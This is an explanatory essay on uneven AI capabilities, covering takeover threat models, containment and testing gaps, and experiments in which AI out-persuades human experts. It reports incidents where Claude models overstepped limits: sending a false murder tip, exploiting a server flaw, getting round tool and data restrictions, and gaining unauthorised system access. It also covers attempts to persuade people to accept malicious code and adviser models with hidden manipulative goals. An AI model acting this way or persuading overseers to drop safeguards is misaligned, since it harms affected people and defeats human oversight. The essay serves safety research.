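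Whether a gap is shrinking can also depend on the scale. In the example of software and computer use, the ratio stays constant, but the difference grows from 98 minutes to 784 in a year. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI capability has no true scale, because equal steps on a benchmark, or on Epoch AI's index, needn't be equal steps in ability.

Comparing dates avoids most of this problem. We can record when AI first beats the best human experts at a stated task in one domain, and how much later it does so in another. If these delays get shorter with each generation of models, that would support predictions of broadly superhuman AI. If they stay at a few years, both sides are partly right, because superhuman ability spreads but AI is always far ahead in some domains and behind in others for a time. If the delays keep growing, as the figures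 for self-driving suggest, that would support predictions of sharp and lasting unevenness.

Shorter delays could mean that one ability lies behind all the others, or that developers worked through the weak areas one at a time. To separate these explanations, Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that models haven't trained on and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. Outsiders don't know what the models have trained on, but a developer does, and could leave one domain out of its reinforcement learning for several generations while testing each new model on that domain. If the scores kept pace with scores in other domains, that would be strong evidence for a shared ability. But the developer would have to leave a known weakness alone for years while its competitors fixed theirs.

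## What unevenness means for containing AI systems

Operators have to contain AI systems now, before anyone knows whether the systems' weak abilities will catch up with their strong ones. Some researchers think weaknesses make a system easier to contain, because it would need people's help to do anything very harmful. Others think a few dangerous strengths can make a system a serious threat, even if it is bad at other things.

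### Why gaps might protect people

Morris and colleagues, who proposed the jaggedness index, make the first argument. A complex harmful act, such as planning a biological attack, usually requires combining reasoning, programming and knowledge of the subject. A system that knew a great deal of biology but couldn't carry out a long plan would get stuck without a person's help. Morris and colleagues think such a system is arguably less likely to slip out of human control than one with more even abilities, partly because people would probably supervise it more closely.

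Gaps can also give people time to prepare. Suppose a harmful plan needs four abilities, and AI becomes good enough at them after one, two, three and seven years. Nobody can use AI to carry out the whole plan until the seventh year, four years after the third ability arrives. But developers usually have commercial reasons to close a gap like that. A company that improves its model's planning so it can manage building projects will probably also make it better at planning an attack.

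An AI system's need for human help is a weaker safeguard if the helpers don't know what they are helping with. A technician who runs one experiment for a system may not know what the result is for.

A system that does only one job is easier to restrict. A program that predicts protein shapes can work without an internet connection, while an agent that runs a small business needs email and access to a bank account. This advantage comes from the narrow job, not from the system's weaknesses. The leading language models are uneven, but people use them for almost everything, so they often get wide access.

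### Crucial capabilities

Kaj Sotala makes the opposite argument in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*. Bostrom and others had argued that an AI might become superintelligent and that a superintelligence could take over the world. Sotala points out that superintelligence matters in this argument only because it is assumed to include the abilities needed for a takeover. A system with only those abilities would be just as dangerous, though it wouldn't count as superintelligent.

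Sotala calls such abilities crucial capabilities. He concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and expects there are others. He also argues that a system can be dangerous without being ahead of people in every dimension of intelligence, in answer to those who dismiss superintelligence because intelligence has many dimensions.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Sotala's is about how few of all possible abilities matter for causing great harm, while Morris and colleagues' is about how many of those few a single plan needs. Being unable to write a decent poem or comfort a patient makes a system safer only if some harmful plan depends on those abilities. So a list of things that AI does badly isn't reassuring unless we know that a dangerous system would need to do some of them well.

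How good a system has to be at a crucial capability to pose a major risk depends on the world's defences. In biological warfare, for example, it depends on how well countries can detect and treat disease. Morris and colleagues worry that AI could suddenly get much better at finding software flaws and endanger power grids or banks before their defenders caught up. Comparing a system with human experts can't settle whether it is dangerous, since a system well below the best experts could still do great damage where defences are poor. Some harm takes no special ability. As Sotala notes, anyone with control of a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war.

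It also depends on how much harm we are worried about. Bostrom described a *decisive strategic advantage*, which is enough of a lead to achieve complete world domination. Sotala adds a lower level, the *major strategic advantage*, which is enough of a lead in technology and other resources to pose a catastrophic risk to society. By "catastrophic" he means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. An uneven system would presumably reach this level first, because causing a disaster takes fewer abilities than ruling the world.

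A system might also act before it was likely to succeed. If several AI systems had conflicting goals, each would have a reason to act before its rivals did, even if its chances were slim. Its weaknesses might then make the attempt fail, but people could still die in it. This scenario assumes that the systems have goals of their own and can reason about their rivals, and an uneven system might be bad at that reasoning.

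Even if a system is bad at escaping, its owners might release it because it makes money, because their competitors have released theirs, or because they believe it is harmless. Sotala also describes a system that officially only advises a company but has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it. Unevenness could make this worse. Morris and colleagues warn that people who see a system do brilliantly at some tasks may overestimate it at others. For example, managers who have profited from a system's pricing advice may follow its advice on safety too.

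### When a strength makes up for a weakness

A machine may not need all the abilities that people use for a task. Garry Kasparov almost certainly had a better feel than Deep Blue for which chess positions were promising, but Deep Blue beat him in 1997 by examining around 200 million positions a second. KataGo beats the best human Go players even though it misjudges some positions that ordinary players get right.

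Something similar could happen with more dangerous tasks. A scientist with limited time needs good taste in choosing which ideas to pursue, but a system that could test every plausible idea would need much less. So it is risky to assume that AI can't do a harmful task just because it lacks an ability that people need for it.

Trying every option works best when failures have no consequences, as when a chess computer evaluates a bad move and rejects it. It works much less well when a failure alerts someone. A system that had to guess which lie a guard would believe couldn't try a thousand of them, because the guard would probably raise the alarm after the first few. Operators who respond to failed attempts, rather than dismissing them as harmless, therefore make it harder for a system to make up for poor judgement with many attempts.

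### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much protection gaps could give. Suppose a route to catastrophe needs four abilities, and the chance that a certain AI system has each one is one half. If the abilities are independent, the chance that it has all four is

½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16,

or about 6 percent. If the abilities always come together, the system has either all four or none, so the chance is 50 percent. Unevenness makes this route eight times less likely to be open.

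Now suppose there are five such routes, each of which needs a different set of four abilities. If all the abilities are independent, the chance that at least one route is open is

1 − (15/16)⁵,

or about 28 percent. With eleven routes it would be 51 percent. If all the abilities come together, extra routes make no difference, and the chance stays at 50 percent. Much of the protection from unevenness therefore disappears if there are many separate ways to cause a catastrophe, as Sotala thinks there are.

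This leaves out the help a system can get. People can supply a missing ability, and so can software tools. If helpers can fill any one gap, the system needs only three of the four abilities, and the figures change a great deal:

| Chance that at least one route is open | Abilities independent | Abilities always together |
|---|---|---|
| One route, no help | 6% | 50% |
| Five routes, no help | 28% | 50% |
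| One route, helpers can fill one gap | 31% | 50% |
| Five routes, helpers can fill one gap in each | 85% | 50% |

A system in the last column has either all four abilities or none. Help makes no difference there, because filling one gap would still leave three. An uneven system often lacks only one ability, which help can supply. So when there are several routes and a little help, unevenness becomes a danger instead of a protection.

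A second model can also fill the first one's gaps. If the two models' strengths are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one of them has any given ability, and a 32 percent chance that together they have all four. Companies often combine models because a team with fewer gaps gets more useful work done.

The numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows how many routes there are or how likely a system is to have each ability, and real abilities come in degrees. Current models' abilities tend to rise together, so the true figures probably lie between the two columns. Most importantly, an open route leads to catastrophe only if the system or the person directing it also attempts the harm and gets past whatever containment is in place. Someone who wanted to do harm would have good reason to look for a system that lacked only one ability and supply it, while an AI acting on its own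 would have to find help.

### Accidents and the Golem problem

Poor planning can stop an AI system from carrying out a complicated plot, but weaknesses that hinder a deliberate attack can also make accidents more likely. Morris and colleagues describe the *Golem problem*, in which a system has superhuman skill in a narrow domain but lacks the common sense to use it safely. The golem of Jewish legend is a powerful clay servant that, in many versions, carries out orders too literally. Similarly, such a system might pursue exactly the goal it was given without anticipating the consequences.

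Some recent cases look a bit like this. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites and servers. They submitted sensitive forms, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions on data and on one of their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

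In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, writing that it might have information and recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the website didn't include a description of the perpetrator. The website marked the tip as spam, and investigators never received it. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October.

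This failure didn't take much skill, since anyone who can type could have sent the same tip. The model failed to act on the fairly obvious point that you shouldn't send invented example text to a murder investigation. This was partly because of its instructions, which told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. Most people wouldn't need a separate rule to know not to send a made-up murder tip. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but also says that ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use.

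Skill mattered more in some of the other cases. Most of them involved what Anthropic calls "persistence", as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. When Claude couldn't complete a task, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The restriction would have stopped a less capable model with the same habit. A more skilled model can therefore do more damage with the same poor judgement, but Claude's skill in these cases doesn't seem to have been superhuman, so they are better evidence of missing judgement than of the full Golem problem.

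"Missing judgement" could mean that a model can't tell that an action is wrong, or that it can tell and goes ahead anyway. In September, Anthropic assessed some more serious incidents, in which models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. It blamed "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". In the incident that worried the company most, the model, Claude Mythos 5, kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. But when researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

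So the model seems to have had the ability it needed but not used it properly during its task. A capability profile would probably miss this problem, because the model might well give the right answer if a separate test asked it whether a system was real.

Containment therefore has to cover ordinary actions as well as highly skilled ones. A monitor built to detect only sophisticated hacking wouldn't flag a few sentences typed into a public form. After discovering these cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Without that access, the model couldn't have sent the false tip, however good or bad its judgement was. But evaluations run this way can't show how models behave on the live internet.

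### What safety tests can rule out

Operators can rely on a system's weaknesses only if they know what those weaknesses are, and an average score doesn't show this. Suppose a test covers ten dangerous abilities, each scored out of 100, and a system becomes dangerous if it scores 90 or more on any of them. One system scores 50 on everything. Another scores 95 on one ability and 40 on the other nine, for an average of 45.5. Only the second system is dangerous, even though its average is lower. The jaggedness index would show that its scores were more uneven, but not which ability had the high score.

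A low score in one domain is only limited evidence about another. Suppose the correlation between models' scores in two domains is 0.7, about what Epoch AI found for benchmarks in different categories. If the scores follow a bell curve, a model that is exactly average in the first domain has about an 8 percent chance of being more than one standard deviation above average in the second. For a model we knew nothing about, the chance would be 16 percent. An average first score therefore halves the estimated chance of a high second score, which is useful but not nearly enough to justify skipping the second test. "Average" here means average among AI models, and that level of ability may already be dangerous.

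Even a direct test of a dangerous ability gives stronger evidence when the system succeeds than when it fails, because a system that fails might have succeeded with different tools, time or instructions. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got very different scores on the same kind of puzzle games depending on such conditions. A system that fails alone may also succeed with a person's help, so testers should try giving it some.

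Testers can't check every combination of abilities, since even 20 abilities can be combined in 4,845 sets of four. They could save a lot of work by looking for an ability that many harmful plans share, such as keeping track of a long project. Suppose each of the five routes in the example needs one shared ability plus three of its own. Without outside help, the chance that at least one route is open is then about 24 percent, a little less than before. But if tests could establish that the shared ability was missing, all five routes would be closed. They would stay closed only as long as nobody supplied the ability from outside, for instance by giving the system project-tracking software.

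Morris and colleagues recommend watching both a system's general level and its highest abilities. AI companies' safety policies already look for high abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Morris and colleagues think a rising general level is also a useful early warning, because it makes dangerous peaks more likely and complex plans easier to carry out. But someone who followed only the general level could miss a sudden jump in a single ability.

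Tests of how a system behaves can also miss problems because the same system may behave well in one run and badly in the next. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a security test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. If each run had the same 9-in-43 chance of going wrong, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had a 31 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Rarer behaviour is even easier to miss, since something that happens once in a thousand runs has a 96 percent chance of not happening in 43.

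Running a test more times helps only if the test resembles the situation in which things go wrong. Before the incidents it assessed in September, Anthropic had never run a test with a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits. Its checks before release showed no sign of misbehaviour that serious. The company has since added such a test, but it thinks other gaps probably remain. It describes building tests that represent how a system behaves in actual use as an open research problem.

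## What unevenness means for persuasion

An AI system that can persuade people may not need hacking skills to get around its containment, because it could persuade the people who run it to lift its restrictions. Social manipulation is also one of Sotala's crucial capabilities. So it matters whether systems far ahead of people in mathematics will also be far ahead at changing people's minds.

### Why AI might be a poor persuader

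We don't expect a number theorist to be unusually good at selling cars. If skills transfer as poorly in AI as in people, a system would need its own practice at persuasion, and sceptics point out that language models get almost none. Models learn about people from what people write and from training on which responses people prefer. That may teach a model to predict what someone believes, but changing the belief is a different task, and learning to predict may not teach it.

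Practice on real people is slow and costs money, and the feedback is noisy because people's answers to a survey question vary for many reasons. Suppose the answers have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, and one style of argument is truly one point better than another. A developer would need about 6,300 conversations in each style to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. To learn about lasting influence, the developer would also have to wait months and ask everyone again.

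People may also be harder to beat at persuasion than at mathematics, because our ancestors' success depended on winning others over and hardly at all on advanced mathematics. Some people doubt that persuasion can improve much beyond the human level. Most famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, so their success may reflect their circumstances more than a general gift for persuasion.

Others think general ability would be enough for superhuman persuasion. A system that understood a person well could test a hundred arguments on its own model of that person before using the best one. It could also persuade people by knowing more, without being especially charming. Some salespeople and cult leaders are clearly unusually persuasive, so a system that combined their different talents would surpass any one of them.

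A slight edge in persuasion might also be enough. A likeable system that won the loyalty of five talented people, and helped them trust one another, could achieve a lot without convincing the general public, though most of the ability would belong to those five people.

Part of the disagreement is about what "persuasion" means. The post *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, on the forum LessWrong, concludes from a personal experiment that bribes and blackmail work better than arguments. That is probably true, but they require money or a secret, and the sceptics' argument is about changing what people believe or do by talking to them.

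### AI against champions and canvassers

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites his prediction and reports the most thorough test so far of AI against expert persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

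In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to rely on information.

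| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 selected people | The best of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations for various causes | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in a major international competition, with about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
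| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, and they chose the issues. The best performers in each expert group won prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Even so, their improvement was small enough to be chance. (The last lead in the table compares them only with AI in the same experiment. On that basis they had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching.)

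In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on the group.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence. (Jack Clark, in *Import AI 462*, gives the difference as 10.8 pence, from an earlier version of the paper.) Claude Opus 4.6 had been the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments, so this result compares the best AI with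 the average canvasser.

AI therefore seems to be superhuman at changing a stranger's stated opinion in a text chat, but no one in the experiments had years of practice at this exact task with good feedback. Hardly anyone does it for a living. Canvassers usually talk to people face to face, and debaters try to impress judges, so research on expertise suggests that both groups would lose some of their skill in a chat window. People who had merely done well in a three-week tournament of such chats did about as well as the canvassers. The tournament players had learned only whether they had reached the next round, not how far they had changed anyone's opinion.

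### Long replies full of facts

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI persuaders to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Those AI persuaders' lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points.

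The restriction also cut the number of factual claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, fell by nearly 12 points, while ratings of how enjoyable and understanding it was fell by only six or seven. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. This is good evidence that the number of claims matters, but the team changed message length and speed together, and long, rapid messages may also persuade people by leaving them less time to think of objections.

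Two of the same researchers led a much larger study the year before. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They varied one factor at a time, then fact-checked 466,769 of the models' claims.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
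| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | +1.6 | Larger models were more accurate if their later training was the same |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | +2.3 | For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.3 | 2.2 percentage points fewer accurate claims |
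| Training to imitate successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, possibly chance | 4.9 points more accurate claims |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | +3.5 | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
| Information about the listener | +0.4 | No separate figure |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so OpenAI's later training seems to have made more difference than ten times the computing power would have. Personal information added surprisingly little, given how much people worry about AI tailoring its arguments to each voter.

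The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the team told one model to invent its facts, the model made more false claims but was no more persuasive. But listeners are poor at noticing false claims. In the later experiments with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had made things up.

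AI can also outdo people at arguing for something false when the listener has money at stake. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz, while a persuader argued for one of the two possible answers to each question. Participants chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet's suggested answer 68 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for human persuaders, who were paid for success. When the suggested answer was wrong, the figures were 46 and 35 percent.

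Liu and colleagues suspected that Claude won by sounding more certain. But in the debater experiments, AI won while using fewer intensifying words than people did, so the volume explanation has more support, at least for politics.

### Is it a social skill?

Much of this advantage looks like near transfer. A model that has read about housing policy and can write a clear paragraph in a second already has most of what it needs to argue about it. The sceptics were mainly talking about the skill of handling people.

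The experiment with the slowed-down AI comes closest to testing that skill. The AI did about as well as debaters with years of competition and eight hours of coaching, although its developers had presumably never trained it specifically to win arguments. That result is hard to reconcile with a prediction that AI will be socially inept. But even a slow AI can choose its 50 words from far more facts than a debater can remember, so it could have matched the debaters even if it was somewhat worse at reading people.

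AI's success at raising money is harder to explain by facts alone. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to support real petitions. A short conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Telling the AI to give facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting signatures, raising the share who signed by 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the others raised it by 23.7.

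Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, success at changing attitudes had a correlation of only 0.05 with success at getting signatures. With so few combinations, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Getting supporters to act may be more like reminding them than winning an argument with them.

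In the charity experiment, the team told Claude to explain what a donation would achieve, which is different from giving facts about a policy. Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on every persuasion technique the team asked about, with the largest gap, 15 points, for helping them form a definite plan to give. Those ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, but Claude may also have been better at the social side of fundraising. Testing a version of Claude slowed to the canvassers' pace would help settle this, but the team didn't do so.

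Persuasive ability also varies with the subject. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) compared Google's Gemini 3 Pro with one-sided information cards. Their 10,101 participants, in Britain, the United States and India, made choices about public policy, investments or health supplements. Gemini generally beat the cards on policy and investments. On health, when Gemini had a hidden goal but was not instructed to manipulate, the people who talked to it were less likely than card readers to become more confident in their original view. Results in India mostly differed from those in the other two countries.

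Telling Gemini to use manipulative tactics such as guilt and fear raised the share of its policy replies that contained them from 9 to 30 percent. The instruction did not make Gemini clearly more persuasive on policy.

### Practising on people, and on machines

The 2025 political study also shows that feedback on persuasion is less expensive than the sceptics assume. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations, with people's opinions measured before and after, to train a model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The later experiments paid £12 an hour. At that rate, with nine minutes per conversation, paying participants for their time in conversation would cost about £100,000, which a large AI company could afford many times over.

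This method raised a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, but the leading companies' models gained only 0.6 points on average. Practice data is therefore affordable, but this amount produced much smaller gains than the recent ones in mathematics. The team only selected among replies the models could already write, so full reinforcement learning on human listeners might achieve more.

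Developers can also let models practise on other models, which costs far less. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small model became more persuasive through reinforcement learning against an AI listener, but remained less persuasive than the leading models. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a method that rewards the persuader after every turn for any change in the simulated listener's beliefs. The skill carried over to AI listeners not used in training.

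It is less clear whether it would carry over to people. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that ordinary language models don't change their minds the way people do. They scored 64 on a measure of human likeness, while a human reference scored 80 and a simulator that explicitly tracked its beliefs scored 81. If simulators like that are good enough to train on, most of the sceptics' argument about cost no longer holds. Otherwise, a model may just learn tricks that don't persuade real people, as with simulated counselling clients. Researchers could find out by training a model on the simulator and then testing it on people.

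Ordinary use provides some feedback on persuasion. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and occasionally one writes that the chatbot has changed their mind. Members of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView publicly mark the comments that changed their minds. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes a field experiment there in which AI comments ranked above most human ones at changing views. But people go to that forum to hear good arguments, so they may be easier to persuade than most.

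### How long the influence lasts

Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month. In September 2026, the researchers who had tested the debaters and canvassers questioned 2,782 of their participants again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about giving to the charity.

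AI's lead over people therefore lasted for months but shrank to 1.5 points. A change that small could swing a close election if a campaign got millions of people to spend 14 minutes arguing with a chatbot. The researchers paid their participants, and campaigns would find it difficult to recruit that many people without doing the same.

There is much less evidence about people who talk to the same chatbot every day. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants felt closer to a chatbot over successive sessions and rated it as more competent, whether or not it was personalised. They also told it more about themselves. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, by contrast, Claude's influence weakened from question to question, apparently because people noticed that some of its advice was bad.

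These results are compatible, since people may come to trust a helpful chatbot and stop trusting one that misleads them. A system that gave good advice for months and then lied once about something important might be much more persuasive than Claude was in the quiz. Neither study tested this. *Talk2AI* (2026), a set of conversations with 770 Italian adults over four sessions, may help researchers study how influence builds up, but most experiments still measure only one conversation.

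### People who are on their guard

An operator who oversees a powerful AI system should already suspect that it might try to manipulate people. Ordinary people who receive such a warning are harder to persuade. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a persuasive chatbot. It shifted their opinions by 12.6 points with no notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent label saying it was an AI, which nearly everyone could tell anyway. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including an order to hide its aim, the shift was only 6.3 points.

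A much vaguer warning works about as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side. The warning cut the change in their opinions by 48 percent. Also telling them which side the AI would take made no clear difference.

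A second AI can also help people resist manipulation. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave an AI adviser a hidden goal, such as getting a user to hire the weaker candidate or to give it access to all their personal files. The adviser succeeded 65 percent of the time, but only 30 percent when a weaker model watched the conversation and privately warned the user about manipulation. The warnings also made people somewhat less willing to follow good advice.

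In all three studies, the AI kept about half of its influence over people who had some protection. The participants were members of the public with little to lose, whereas a trained overseer has a rule to follow, colleagues to consult and a job at stake, and can take a day to think. Slightly changing someone's opinion about housing policy is also quite different from persuading them to switch off a safeguard, because an overseer could become several points more sympathetic to a system's request and still refuse it.

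There is no good evidence yet about how often AI could persuade such a person to break a rule. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) notes that researchers have not yet studied this threat systematically. It does mention an attempt during an evaluation, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to convince people working on an open-source software project to accept malicious code. A high score on opinion surveys doesn't show how often such attempts would work on people whose job is to stop them.

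Small chances can add up if a system can approach many people. If each of 50 employees had a 1 percent chance of giving in, and their decisions were independent, the chance of at least one giving in would be about 39 percent. Requiring two particular people to approve a request would cut the chance to 1 in 10,000, though their decisions are unlikely to be fully independent if they hear the same argument.

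Operators could also limit how much a system may write to the people who approve its requests. AI lost its lead over expert debaters when it was held to human length and speed, and short messages are easier to check for false claims. To test whether such limits protect overseers, researchers could pay trained staff to enforce a rule for several weeks while an AI they depend on for their work occasionally tries to talk them out of it. The study could compare short messages with unlimited ones, and AI with skilled human persuaders. This would measure the ability that matters for containment much more directly than another survey of political opinions.
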